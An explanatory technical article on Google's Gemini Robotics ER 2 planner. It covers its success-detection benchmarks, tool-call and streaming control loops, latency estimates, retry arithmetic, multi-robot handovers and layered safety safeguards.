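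ER 2 scored 82.4% at detecting success from video, only 1.4 points ahead of Claude Opus 5, which had come last on progress classification. If the two scores came from separate random samples, each sample would need nearly 6,000 videos to show that such a small lead wasn't chance. About 150 would be enough for ER 2's 11.2-point lead on progress classification. Fewer would be enough in both cases if the models judged the same videos, as they probably did. Google hasn't disclosed how many videos it used, so the two models could be tied on success detection.

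All five models scored higher on images than on video. But the two tests may cover different tasks, so the higher scores don't show that a robot should go back to using still images.

Accuracy can also mislead when the numbers of successes and failures differ. If 80 of 100 attempts succeeded, a model that always answers "success" scores 80% but never identifies a failure. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the percentage of successes and the percentage of failures that the model recognises. This model would score 50%, the same as guessing. Google reports plain accuracy and doesn't give the proportion of failures in its test.

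*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public collections and scored them by balanced accuracy. Three-quarters of the failures were unstaged. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, is an older relative of the model ER 2 is built on. It scored 0.77, so it was wrong about one time in four. The two models trained for general robot work scored only 0.61 and 0.54. ER 2 was not tested, but its 82.4% on Google's videos would be a strong result if it held up on *FailBench*.

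The models did well when they could judge the outcome by seeing which object had moved. They performed close to chance when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way in, and none exceeded 0.60 on such assembly tasks. Google's light bulb example is similar, because the last quarter-turn tightens the bulb but hardly changes the image. A force sensor in the robot's wrist would probably detect whether the bulb is tight better than any camera.

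Navasardyan and colleagues also found that the models tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous. Longer reasoning didn't fix this, and wrong answers tended to come with more reasoning than right ones. Cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome improved the best model's results by a little over two percentage points. A developer could try this with ER 2's agentic vision.

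A bias towards reporting success is more dangerous for a robot than a bias towards reporting failure. A robot that misses a failure goes on to steps that depend on the failed one, whereas a false alarm only makes it repeat a step.

### Playing the video backwards

In a video of a successful task, progress increases with time. A model that scores a robot's progress throughout an attempt can therefore look accurate by giving later frames higher scores, without understanding the task. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents tests designed to expose this, using 2,792 recordings of 35 tasks, 15 in simulation and 20 on real robots.

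One test plays a video of a successful attempt forwards and then backwards. The score should rise as the robot puts the objects in the box and fall as they come out again. The researchers measure this with a rank correlation, which is 100 if the scores follow the correct order perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it. One version of TOPReward, a method that uses a language model to judge completion, reached 93.6 on ordinary forward videos but only 25.3 when they added the reversed half. It had mostly learned to give later frames higher scores, so a robot that relied on it might not detect that it was losing progress.

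Google's general-purpose Gemini 4 Argon did much better, scoring 93.3 forwards and 88.5 with the reversal. It did worse on recordings in which the robot repeats an action and the scene looks much the same as before, so the model has to keep track of what the robot has already done. It scored 52.2 on these, compared with 89.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Liu and colleagues had prompted GPT-6.1 Sol to keep counting finished work as progress unless it was undone. A developer using ER 2 could also try this.

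Failures were harder to pinpoint. The researchers took the start of the largest fall in a model's score as its estimate of when something had gone wrong. For Gemini 4 Argon, the average error was 34.8% of the recording's length, or about 21 seconds in a one-minute video. If failures began at evenly spread times, always naming the middle of the video would give an average error of 25%. The researchers inferred the time from a curve and didn't ask the model for it, so Argon's result isn't comparable with ER 2's 0.96 seconds. But it suggests that finding the moment of failure may be much harder than finding the moment of success, and Google's published example covers only success.

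Gemini 4 Argon also had trouble judging failed repairs. When a robot tried to correct an error and failed, the model's score should have dropped once the failure was visible, but it dropped only 53.7% of the time.

Another test keeps the video the same and changes the instruction. When the changed instruction named a different object, Gemini 4 Argon scored the correct instruction higher in 66.5% of cases, the wrong one higher in most of the others, and the two equally in the rest. A robot that has put the wrong bottle in the crate could therefore get full marks, which is another reason to check the object separately before counting the step as done.

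RoboValue's results are a useful guide to what Google's five-band test could miss, because a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish steady progress from a reversal or a failed repair. However, RoboValue didn't include any Gemini Robotics ER model, and Gemini 4 Argon is a different model from ER 2.

The same model appears in *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), which compares judgements of progress with what physically happened in a simulated factory. In 36 runs of a task that involved unloading a production line, Gemini 4 Argon judged the outcome correctly 81% of the time, excluding runs it called unclear. It judged a quarter of the failed runs to be successes. When the robot completed a job, the model's estimate of progress rose noticeably only 44% of the time.

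## Running a robot through tool calls and live streaming

Detecting a failed step only helps if the robot's software can respond in time. Google offers developers two ways to run ER 2's loop of tool calls and results. The standard endpoint handles each exchange as a separate request, while the streaming endpoint keeps one session open and receives pictures, sound and text throughout the task.

### The control loop

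In its streaming guide, Google builds the loop in a single Python script. The developer first declares the robot's functions and their parameters. The example, `navigate`, takes the name of a waypoint and sends the robot there. ER 2 receives only the function's declaration, not its code, so a vague description can lead to the wrong action even when the code works. The declaration also marks `navigate` as a blocking call, so ER 2 waits for the result before it chooses the next action.

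The program then opens a session over a WebSocket, a connection that lets both sides send messages at any time. It sends typed commands, camera frames as JPEG images, and uncompressed microphone audio. Meanwhile, a receive loop listens for ER 2's messages and prints any text they contain. If a message contains a tool call, the program runs the named function on the robot and returns the result with the call's ID, so that ER 2 can match it to the request. ER 2 then chooses the next action, so the developer doesn't have to write out the whole sequence in advance.

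ER 2 can also request speech through a function call, just as it requests an arm movement. Google's `send_message` function takes a recipient and a message, and the developer's program passes the message to separate speech software.

The script is a template and needs some work. It reads the developer's access key through a Python module that it never imports, so it would stop with an error before connecting. The robot function only prints its own name and returns "success". The script also runs this function inside the receive loop, so a real ten-second walk would freeze the whole program for ten seconds, including any code that sends camera frames. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API*, a general guide to Google's live models, warns about this problem and advises developers to move slow functions to a background task.

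### Spot fetches a snack

Hansen and Xu demonstrated the loop with Boston Dynamics' Spot, a robot with an arm on its back. A person asked for a snack in ordinary language and Spot fetched some popcorn. ER 2 called Spot's existing functions for navigation and arm movement, which take the place of the VLA used on other robots.

Google published the code on GitHub, and Agentpedia, a website with guides for AI developers, describes how the parts fit together. An agent server holds the session with ER 2 and queues the incoming video, sound and text. A dispatcher matches each tool call to a method in the robot's adapter. Spot's adapter then passes the request to a service that runs the robot's navigation, arm and cameras. The sample also has adapters for Tinybot, a much simpler robot that pans and tilts, and for a human operator. A developer with a different robot would write a new adapter and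 robot service and keep the rest of the code.

Spot had already done a similar job with an older model. Boston Dynamics' *Tools for your to do list with Spot and Gemini Robotics* is an account by two of the company's engineers, Issac Ross and Nikhil Devraj, of how ER 1.5 had Spot tidy shoes and drinks cans in a living room. They limited the model to moving between locations, taking pictures, identifying objects, grasping them and putting them down. With functions like these, a request for popcorn might go as follows (the sequence and most of the replies are invented):

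| ER model's tool call | What Spot's software does | Result it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the snack table | Plans a route and walks there | "I have arrived" |
| Take a picture with the gripper camera | Photographs the table | The picture |
| Pick up the popcorn at this point in the picture | Works out the grasp and closes the gripper | "I picked up the object" |
| Go to the person | Walks back with the popcorn | "I have arrived" |
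| Put down the object | Lowers the arm and opens the gripper | "I put down the object" |

Ross and Devraj compare the model to a person driving Spot from its tablet controller. The operator selects an object on the screen, and Spot works out the details of the grasp.

They found that small changes in the wording of function descriptions made a noticeable difference. Short descriptions such as "take a picture" didn't produce the behaviour they wanted. In a longer description, they told the model to start with the gripper camera on arrival, and warned that the front cameras are too low to show what is on a raised surface. Without that warning, a Spot looking for popcorn might photograph the legs of the table.

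The functions' results matter just as much. If Spot was already holding something, the grasping function returned "I can't pick up something while my hand is full", so the model could put the object down first. This information comes from the robot's own state, so getting it doesn't require interpreting an image.

Neither demonstration comes with a success rate. Boston Dynamics calls its own "an experimental step and not a hardened application", and Hansen and Xu don't mention how many attempts the popcorn took.

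### Monitoring the scene with a heartbeat

The streaming endpoint accepts video, but ER 2 doesn't respond to a new frame alone. If Spot dropped the popcorn in view of its camera, ER 2 wouldn't react until somebody spoke or the program sent some text. Google's solution is a heartbeat, in which the program sends the latest frame about once a second with a short text asking ER 2 to inspect the scene and choose whether to acknowledge, start the next step or finish. The same pattern suits jobs where the robot mostly waits, such as watching a container until its contents reach a certain level.

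Google's heartbeat text has no option for a failed step. It only calls for a new instruction when the current step is complete, though ER 2 might order the step again anyway. Agentpedia suggests asking whether the step is idle, progressing, blocked, complete or unsafe, which would cover a failed grasp. It also recommends checking ER 2's answer against the robot's own sensors before moving on. For example, the sensors could show that the gripper has closed completely and so isn't holding any popcorn, even if the image suggests otherwise.

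Google has revised the heartbeat since the release. In July, the program sent one every second whether or not ER 2 had answered the last, and Google advised developers to keep it running during movements so that the model could monitor a grasp or a pour. By August, Google had added a warning that a heartbeat counts as a user message and interrupts any answer in progress. If ER 2 needed 1.2 seconds to answer, the July code would have interrupted every answer. By the end of October, Google had changed the code to wait for ER 2 to finish before sending the next heartbeat, and had dropped the advice about movements. The program still aims to send one heartbeat a second, but if an answer takes three seconds, the next heartbeat comes three seconds after the last.

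### The standard and streaming endpoints

Both endpoints accept the same kinds of input and have the same token limits. Their other features differ, according to Google's specification:

| Feature | Standard | Streaming |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous session (Live API) | No | Yes |
| Function calling | Yes | Yes |
| Google Search | Yes | Yes |
| Thinking | Yes | Yes |
| Code execution | Yes | No |
| Structured output | Yes | No |
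| Caching of repeated input | Yes | No |
| Batches of requests | Yes | No |

Google DeepMind's product page lists the Live API, code execution and structured output as features of ER 2, but no single endpoint offers all three.

Agentic vision isn't available in streaming, because ER 2 can't run the code that crops and enlarges a gauge. Streaming also lacks structured output, which forces a reply into a fixed format such as a list of labelled points. ER 2 may well use the right format if the prompt asks for it, but the program has to handle replies that don't. Function calls can partly make up for this. For example, a developer could declare a function called `report_position` that takes two whole numbers, and ER 2 would call it to report coordinates.

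The standard endpoint has no open session. ER 2 responds only when the program sends a request, so it can't react to anything that happens between requests. Google's example with the blue block and the orange bowl uses this endpoint. The program runs the functions that ER 2 calls, returns the results and requests the next step, for up to 15 rounds. If ER 2 made the nine calls one at a time and took two seconds for each (an assumed figure), the arm would stand still for a total of 18 seconds.

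That example also has a flaw that is easy to copy. The program sends a picture only at the start, and every later request contains only "success" messages. ER 2's final report that the block is in the bowl is therefore not based on any picture taken after the arm moved. A program for a real robot should send a new picture with each result.

Developers can use both endpoints together. For example, a streaming session could run the robot and include a function called `read_gauge`, which sends a sharp photograph to the standard endpoint and returns the reading. The robot can wait for the answer while it stands in front of the gauge.

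### How long a session lasts

Google advises developers to keep the session open for the whole task, but the general limits on its live models complicate this. According to Google's *Session management with Live API*, a session with sound and video ends after two minutes unless the developer turns on compression of its history. Each connection also closes after about ten minutes, and the program must then reconnect and resume the session. *Manage sessions for the Live API*, from Google's app development platform Firebase, says that a warning arrives about 60 seconds before the connection closes.

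These documents don't mention ER 2, but the streaming guide gives no other limits. Its sample script doesn't turn on compression or resumption. If the general limits apply, a robot running that script would lose its planner after two minutes, although Google advertises tasks that last several minutes.

During compression, the server discards or summarises the oldest parts of the session, which usually include the person's request to the robot. Spot might reach the table after a long search with no record of which snack it came for. The developer could put the task in the system instructions, which are written before the session starts and always kept. The program could also repeat the task in every heartbeat, along with a list of the steps already done.

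Firebase counts 258 tokens for each second of video, and the text of Google's heartbeat adds about 78, at four characters per token. Sending one heartbeat a second therefore uses around 336 tokens per second, not counting ER 2's answers. By default, compression starts when the session has used 80% of its token allowance, so it would begin after about five minutes and cut the history roughly in half.

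### Thinking ahead while acting

Hansen and Xu write that ER 2's design lets a robot "think" about what comes next while it acts, without "stop-and-think" pauses. Google DeepMind's product page repeated the claim about thinking and still included it in December. Two rules in the streaming guide limit how far that claim can be true: physical actions must use blocking calls, and ER 2 accepts at most one image a second.

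Google Cloud explains that when a live model makes a blocking call, it produces no further output until the result arrives. If Spot's grasping function is blocking and returns its result once the popcorn is in the gripper, ER 2 can't choose the next action during the grasp. Spot then has to stand holding the popcorn until ER 2 responds again. This stop-and-think pause may be short.

Meanwhile, the VLA or controller keeps moving the arm without consulting ER 2, and the camera and microphone keep recording. ER 2 can also make non-blocking calls, which run in the background while it continues. These suit searches, other lookups and speech. Google's `send_message` declaration doesn't specify whether the call is blocking, but Google Cloud lists non-blocking as the default, so Spot could keep talking while ER 2 picks its next move.

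The non-blocking default is risky for movements. If a developer forgets to mark the grasp as blocking, ER 2 may send the command to lift the arm before the gripper has closed. Google Cloud also warns that a model occasionally repeats a call before the first result has arrived. A repeated "move forward one metre" sends the robot a metre too far, though a repeated "go to the kitchen" does no harm. The program should ignore a duplicate call while the original is still running.

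Heartbeats can conflict with blocking calls. Under Google Cloud's general rule, new user input cancels a blocking call in progress, and a heartbeat counts as user input. If ER 2 follows that rule, the first heartbeat after Spot sets off would cancel the call. Spot might keep walking after ER 2 had stopped waiting for the call to finish, because the function runs on the developer's computer. Google's streaming guide doesn't explain how to avoid this.

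A developer could avoid the problem with a function that starts the movement and immediately returns "started". The call then blocks for only a moment, so ER 2 can use heartbeats to follow the movement and can work out the next step. The function in Google's heartbeat text, `run_instruction`, probably works this way, since ER 2 is meant to check on a step that is still under way. Google's claim is plausible with this design.

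A drawback of this design is that the function's result no longer shows that the movement is over, so ER 2 has to infer that from one picture a second. A plan made during a movement can also be out of date by the time the robot is ready to carry it out. Agentpedia recommends attaching the time of the latest observation to every command, so that the program can discard the command if the scene has changed. Google hasn't published measurements of the pause between steps for either ER 2 or ER 1.6, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

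### A delay budget

If the popcorn slips out of the gripper, a robot such as Spot has to send a camera frame to Google's servers, wait for ER 2 to answer, and then act on the answer. Google hasn't published a figure for how long this whole process takes with ER 2, but other sources allow a rough estimate.

*CLIFT* (2026) describes a Unitree G1 humanoid running Gemini Robotics On-Device, one of Google's VLAs. The VLA plans 1.6 seconds of movement at a time and makes a new plan only after the robot has carried out the old one. It may therefore take up to 1.6 seconds, or 0.8 on average, before the VLA starts planning for a new instruction.

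The closest figure for how long the model takes to answer comes from a developer's forum post about a speech translation system, *Gemini Live Native latency increases over session (real-time translation)*. The delay rose from about 0.3 seconds to between 1.2 and 1.4 seconds after a few minutes, and restarting the session brought it back down.

| Source of delay | Average or good case | Slow case | Basis |
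|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next frame | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | Published limit of one frame a second |
| Network, both directions | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | Assumed |
| Model's answer | 0.3 s | 1.4 s | One developer's report on another live model |
| Waiting for the VLA's next plan | 0.8 s | 1.6 s | Published for a VLA on a Unitree G1 |
| **Total** | **1.7 s** | **4.2 s** | |

The slow case takes even longer with the heartbeat code from October, because the next frame has to wait for the previous answer. That answer takes 1.6 seconds including the network, which raises the total to 4.8 seconds, though the developer's figures may already include some network time.

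ER 2 may also be slower than a translation model because it has to reason about a picture. Google warns that high-resolution pictures, complex questions and high thinking levels add time, and recommends the medium thinking level as a compromise.

In 1.7 seconds, a robot walking at one metre a second covers 1.7 metres. A faster ER 2 would help only a little, since the total delay would still be 1.4 seconds even if it answered instantly. Shorter plans from the VLA would help more, and so would a stop function that bypasses the VLA, which would save 0.8 seconds on average. The "sub-second latency" that Hansen and Xu mention can therefore describe at most ER 2's part of the chain. Controllers on the robot itself must handle anything faster, such as catching a stumble.

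ER 2 runs on Google's servers, so those controllers also have to take over when the connection fails. Agentpedia recommends that the robot then stop or hold a safe position.

### ER 2 and ER 1.6 under three kinds of control

When a robot fails to put the popcorn on the table, either the planner or the arm may be at fault. Google's main test of orchestration helps to tell these apart, because ER 2 and ER 1.6 each directed three different "bodies": a VLA on a real robot, a VLA in simulation, and a robot under teleoperation by a person. Hansen and Xu show the results in a chart, which Utomo transcribed:

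| What carries out the instructions | ER 1.6 | ER 2 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (teleoperation) | 63.6% | 74.0% | 10.4 |
| VLA on a real robot | 48.6% | 60.0% | 11.4 |
| VLA in simulation | 37.4% | 42.9% | 5.5 |

A skilled operator rarely drops things, so most failures under teleoperation should come from the planner. For example, it may put steps in the wrong order or move on before a step is finished. With a VLA, there are also failures of movement. A simulation can repeat exactly the same starting scene for both planners, although simulated objects don't slip and bend quite like real ones.

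If the scores are success rates on the same tasks, ER 2 failed 40% of the time with the real VLA and 26% with a person operating the robot. About 14 points of the failures would then come from the VLA's movements and up to 26 from planning, which would make the planner the bigger problem. This split is rough because, as Utomo notes, a person can fill in what an unclear instruction leaves out, so the teleoperation score may overstate how well the planner works. An operator can also misunderstand a good instruction, which would make the planner look worse than it is.

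The low scores in simulation are also a reason for caution. The VLA may perform poorly on simulated images, or the simulated tasks may have been harder. If the tasks differed between modes, we can learn very little from subtracting the scores.

Hansen and Xu's text doesn't name the tasks or the robots, and gives neither the number of trials nor the definition of success.

If both planners had the same number of trials with the real VLA, and each trial either succeeded or failed, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 35, with 17 successes for ER 1.6 and 21 for ER 2. Four extra successes in 35 trials could easily be luck. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for that gap with about 145 trials per model, and for the smaller gap in simulation with about 610. Google may have run far more than 35 trials, and ER 2 did come out ahead in all three modes, which would be somewhat unlikely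 if it were no better.

### What a retry is worth

Small failure rates add up over a long task. A robot that succeeds at each step of a five-step task 80% of the time completes the whole task only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Now suppose that the planner notices 90% of failures and can order one retry per step. A step then succeeds either at the first attempt, or after a failure that the planner notices and a retry that works:

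0.8 + (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.944

The whole task succeeds 0.944⁵ ≈ 75% of the time. The robot finishes more than twice as many tasks as before, without any improvement to the arm. Noticing every failure would raise the success rate to 82%. Unlimited retries with the original 90% detection would raise it only to 88%, because some failures would still go unnoticed.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation depends on assumptions that often fail on a real robot. It treats every attempt as independent, so a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt. But a bag that was too slippery to grip the first time will still be too slippery the second time. If only 40% of retries work, the task succeeds 50% of the time. The planner can improve the odds by changing, for example, the grip or the direction of approach. Steps can also affect each other, as when a slightly misplaced cup makes pouring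 harder.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Some only waste time, such as when the robot tries to pick up something it is already holding and gets an error message. In other cases, the robot undoes a finished step and has to repeat it, with another chance of failing.

Finally, it assumes that the robot can undo every failure, but a robot that spills coffee can't put it back in the pot.

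The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row:

| Assumptions | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 80.0% | 33% |
| One retry, 90% of failures noticed | 94.4% | 75% |
| The same, but only 40% of retries work | 87.2% | 50% |
| The same, but a quarter of failures are permanent | 90.8% | 62% |
| The same, but the robot redoes 10% of its successes | 92.8% | 69% |
| One retry, 82.4% of both failures and successes judged correctly | 90.4% | 60% |

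The last row uses ER 2's score for detecting success from video. It assumes that the model recognises successes and failures equally well, which Google hasn't shown, and that each false alarm makes the robot redo the step. The resulting 60% is almost twice the figure without retries, so a success detector can be well worth using even if it makes mistakes.

Retrying cannot fix a permanent failure, so it is best to check before a step that could cause one. For example, a robot should make sure the cup is upright and under the spout before it pours coffee.

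## Coordinating several robots

Retrying doesn't help if a robot can't do the step at all. A two-armed robot fixed to a bench can't fetch a bottle from a shelf across the room, but a humanoid can bring the bottle to it. Hansen and Xu also argue for mixing different kinds of robots, citing a wheeled rover that does well indoors and a humanoid that may cope better with uneven ground.

Robots that share a job have to divide the work by what each can do and track where objects are and which robot is holding them. They also have to time each handover and cope when one of them fails.

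### The garage demonstration

Google demonstrated robot collaboration using Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid and the two-armed Franka F3 Duo. Hansen and Xu name the robots and link to a video, but their text doesn't describe the task. MindStudio's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026), a software company's blog post, gives a fuller account but no source for its details.

According to MindStudio, the robots had to tidy a garage by picking up a scrubbing mitt and a spray bottle, carrying them to a bin, packing the tools into a kit and putting the kit away. One robot finished its part, then called on the other to finish packing and close the kit. Each robot ran its own copy of the same model and decided for itself when to act.

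MindStudio doesn't say which robot did which part. The Duo probably did the packing, since it is fixed in place and can't carry things across a garage. Parada also says the VLA can do tight packing with the Duo's two-fingered grippers. "The same model" could mean ER 2, the VLA or both.

This video shows that two different robots can share a job under ER 2, but not how often they succeed. Hansen and Xu give no success rate, number of trials or comparison with ER 1.6 for collaboration, although they compare the two models on several other abilities. MindStudio mentions robots retrying failed grasps in Google's demonstrations, but doesn't mention one robot taking over because the other had failed.

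Google's later publications don't seem to include results for robots working together. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) summarises the November results for the successor VLA, which cover more than 200 real-world tasks and a factory trial, but no multi-robot work. In December, Google DeepMind's product page still advertised two robots dividing the work on a single task, but gave no figures. SiliconANGLE wrote at the launch that ER 2 could split a long chore among "several" robots, but the only pairing Google has named is Apollo 2 and the Duo.

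The robots' individual skills also limit what they can do together. *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reports success rates for single robots of 92%, 44% and 40% on different tasks. If a job needs one action from each of two robots and each action succeeds 92% of the time, both succeed about 85% of the time. At 44% each, both succeed only about 19% of the time, even with perfect coordination.

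### What "shared semantic understanding" can mean

Hansen and Xu write that the robots communicate through "a shared semantic understanding". They don't define the phrase or describe a message format or a common map. They probably mean that the robots communicate in words instead of motor commands.

Apollo 2 has five-fingered hands with 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), while the Duo's grippers only open and close, so the Duo can't use a command that bends one of Apollo's fingers. Both robots can use a message such as "the spray bottle is on the bench", because each robot's VLA can turn it into movements for its own body. If both planners are copies of ER 2, they will probably also use words in the same way.

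Words are less reliable for describing positions. "The bottle on the left" means different bottles to two robots facing each other across a bench. Sending ER 2's image coordinates wouldn't help, because [376, 508] marks a different place in Apollo's image than in the Duo's.

The robots' software could convert positions into a common coordinate system, but a walking robot's estimate of its own position and heading is rarely exact. If Apollo's heading estimate is off by two degrees, the position it reports for an object 1.5 m away will be off by about 5 cm. It is usually better for Apollo to name the object and the Duo to find it with its own camera. If there are two similar bottles on the bench, the message needs to include a detail that looks the same from both robots' positions, such as the colour of the cap.

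### A handover, call by call

Google's streaming guide includes functions for a handover between robots, but no code for a complete one. Its `send_message` function can address a person or another robot, and the guide gives "duo" as an example of a robot's name. The table shows an invented sequence in which Apollo passes a spray bottle to the Duo, using this function and two others from the guide. The sequence assumes each robot has its own copy of ER 2.

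| Robot | Tool call | Check before the next call |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | `run_instruction`: pick up the spray bottle | Apollo's camera shows the bottle in its hand |
| Apollo | `navigate`: the bench | The function returns "arrived" |
| Apollo | `send_message` to Duo: "I'm holding out the spray bottle" | Duo's camera shows the bottle, and one gripper is empty |
| Duo | `run_instruction`: grip the bottle and hold still | The gripper's sensors register an object |
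| Duo | `send_message` to Apollo: "I have it, let go" | Apollo's camera shows the gripper around the bottle |
| Apollo | `run_instruction`: open the hand | The hand's sensors show that it is open |
| Apollo | `send_message` to Duo: "I've let go" | Duo's camera shows that Apollo's hand is clear |
| Duo | `run_instruction`: put the bottle in the kit | Duo's camera shows the bottle in the kit |

Apollo must hold the bottle until the Duo has a grip, or the bottle will fall. The Duo must not pull until Apollo has let go, or the robots will pull against each other, which could damage a hand or unbalance the humanoid.

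The drawback is the time this takes. Between the Duo's grip and its next movement, the two planners must give four answers in total, and a VLA must start a new plan twice. Using the rough delays estimated for a single robot (0.4 seconds per answer, including the network, and 0.8 seconds per new VLA plan), this adds up to 3.2 seconds, or 9.6 seconds in the slow case. Neither figure includes the movements or any wait for a new picture.

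The guide's `send_message` also speaks each message aloud before delivering it. This lets people nearby follow what the robots are doing, but two messages of two seconds each would raise the 3.2 seconds to 7.2.

A developer could let the robots' own controllers handle the release. ER 2 would bring the robots together, and Apollo's hand would open when its sensors detected a steady pull. It would be simpler for Apollo to put the bottle on the bench. Timing would then hardly matter, but the bench would need a free space and the bottle would have to stay where Apollo left it.

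Handovers also reduce the time that a second robot saves. Suppose six tools need to go into a kit, and each takes 60 seconds to fetch and 40 to pack. One humanoid working alone needs 600 seconds. If Apollo fetches and the Duo packs each tool while Apollo gets the next, they finish in 400 seconds, some of which the Duo spends waiting for Apollo. A seven-second handover for each tool raises this to 442 seconds, which cuts the saving from a third to about a quarter. Parada writes that robots can team up to "finish the job faster", but gives no times.

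Recovery depends on which robot fails and how. If the Duo's gripper slips, its planner can report the slip and try again while Apollo keeps hold of the bottle. If the Duo loses its connection, no report arrives, so Apollo needs a time limit after which it puts the bottle down and calls a person. The limit must be longer than a slow but normal reply takes, or Apollo may put the bottle down just as the Duo reaches for it.

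Apollo could also take over the packing if the Duo broke down, but the Duo couldn't take over the fetching. The whole job would therefore stop if Apollo fell.

### One planner or two

Google's guide says that robots can coordinate through the streaming endpoint, reporting the state of the task and delegating parts of it "through a shared session". This suggests a single copy of ER 2 that receives both robots' camera feeds and can call both robots' functions. The `send_message` function treats another robot as a "peer agent", which better fits MindStudio's account of separate copies. The guide doesn't explain how these two designs fit together, so developers have to choose between them.

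A single planner can take one instruction, such as "put the tools away", and divide the work without the robots having to exchange messages that might get lost. It can also combine the two robots' views, for instance when a box hides the bottle from Apollo but not from the Duo. Adding a third robot of another make mostly means describing its functions to the planner, if the robot already has software to carry them out.

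But blocking calls slow down a single planner. While Apollo takes 20 seconds to walk to the shelf, ER 2 can't give the Duo a new task unless the walking function returns "started" immediately. ER 2 could also call a function for each robot in the same message, but the developer would have to change Google's sample script, which runs those calls one after another.

If the limit of one picture a second applies to the whole session, two robots could each send a picture only every two seconds. The program could instead join the two pictures into one, but each robot's view would have less detail if the total size stays the same.

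Sharing a session also means that if it closes, both robots lose their planner at once, perhaps while one is handing the bottle to the other. With separate sessions, if one closes, the other robot can at least finish its step and put things down safely. Separate sessions don't help if the building's internet connection fails, so each robot still needs its own safe stop.

Views of the scene can conflict whether the robots share one planner or each have their own. Apollo's last picture may show the bottle on the bench after the Duo has picked it up. A single planner could then conclude that there are two bottles, while two planners could each act on a different view of the scene. Labelling every picture and message with the robot's name and the time would help, and planners should rely on the gripper sensors to determine which robot is holding what.

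Two copies of ER 2 are also a weaker check on each other than they may seem. If the model tends to mistake a half-closed kit for a closed one, both copies will probably make that mistake. A force sensor or latch switch would be a more independent check.

### Task allocation with and without language models

Roboticists were dividing work among robots long before language models existed. In the classical approach, an engineer lists the tasks and estimates how long each robot would need for each one. A program then searches for the best assignment. To finish as early as possible, it minimises

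T = maxᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ

where cᵢⱼ is the time robot i needs for task j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if robot i gets the task and 0 otherwise. T is the total working time of the busiest robot.

Suppose the Duo can sort the tools in 40 seconds and wipe the bench in 30, while Apollo needs 90 and 50. The Duo is faster at both, but the robots finish soonest if the Duo sorts while Apollo wipes, which takes 50 seconds instead of the 70 the Duo would need alone.

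Two tasks can be divided between two robots in four ways, but 20 tasks can be divided among five robots in about 95 trillion ways. In *A Formal Analysis and Taxonomy of Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*, Gerkey and Matarić (2004) showed that the simplest type of problem, with one task per robot and no later tasks to schedule, can be solved quickly and exactly. Harder types include tasks that need two robots at once, such as a handover. For these, engineers usually settle for a good assignment that may not be the best.

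The classical approach can give guarantees, but only for the problem as the engineer specified it. An instruction like "Tidy the garage" doesn't include a list of tasks or times. A language model can produce the list, and can work out from a description that the Duo can't walk to the shelf, but it doesn't guarantee that its division of the work is good, or even possible.

Researchers had already tested language models in this role in *RoCo* (Mandi, Jain and Song, 2023), which gave each robot arm its own model. The models planned through dialogue, proposed paths for the arms, and revised the plan when a program reported problems such as a collision. This resembles what MindStudio describes in the garage, with the collision check as an extra safeguard.

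*Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) compared one central planner, a separate planner for each robot, and two mixtures of these on four simulated tasks. The mixture in which a central model drafted the plan and the robots' own models commented on it succeeded most often and coped best with more robots. The simulations were two-dimensional and the language models are now old, so the ranking may not hold for ER 2. Still, it suggests that developers should try a mixture before settling on a central planner or separate ones.

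In February 2025, before Google's demonstration, the robot maker Figure showed two of its humanoids putting away groceries together, both running its VLA, Helix. Figure's prompts told each robot what to do, such as handing a bag of biscuits to the robot beside it, whereas ER 2 is meant to work out how to divide the job itself. Google's two robots also have very different bodies.

Developers can combine ER 2 with a classical scheduler, because ER 2 can call any function they define. It could turn "tidy the garage" into a list of tasks, note which robots can do each one, and pass the list to a scheduling program. The program would assign the tasks, and if a robot failed, ER 2 would call the program again with the remaining tasks. Estimates of how long each task takes should come from the robots' past attempts where possible, since even an exact scheduler can produce a poor plan from poor estimates.

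## Safety tests and their limits

A robot can carry out every step of a plan correctly and still hurt somebody. Suppose it is asked to take coffee to the next room, where the only person is a toddler. The robot may carry the cup without spilling and hand it over gently, and the child still gets burned. No limit on the arm's force would prevent this, because the danger comes from giving a hot drink to a small child.

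### Three kinds of safeguard

Physical safeguards restrict the robot's actions regardless of the planner's commands. They include force and speed limits, collision detection and the emergency stop button, and are built into the robot's controllers and wiring. Semantic safety depends on how the planner interprets the scene. Content policy covers the kinds of harmful text that Google doesn't want any Gemini model to write.

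| Safeguard | Example | What ER 2 can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | A limit on gripping force | It can request a stop or a lower speed if the developer provides a function for this |
| Semantic | Keeping hot coffee away from a child | It decides directly, through the tool calls it makes or refuses to make |
| Content policy | Declining to write harmful text | It controls its own answers, but these may have little to do with movement |

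A developer shouldn't give ER 2 any function that raises a force limit or releases an emergency stop, because one bad answer could then remove the protection against the model's other errors.

Google DeepMind reports in the model card that ER 2 performs about as well on content policy as Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model it builds on, so the robotics training doesn't seem to have weakened the base model's restrictions. But an instruction can comply with any content policy and still be physically dangerous, such as "put the pan on the sofa" when the pan has just come off the stove.

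Google DeepMind's robot safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, groups the safeguards slightly differently, as semantic, physical and operational. Operational safeguards usually concern the site and its staff, such as who may enter the robot's area. The page compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but a hazard has to pass through every slice to cause an accident.

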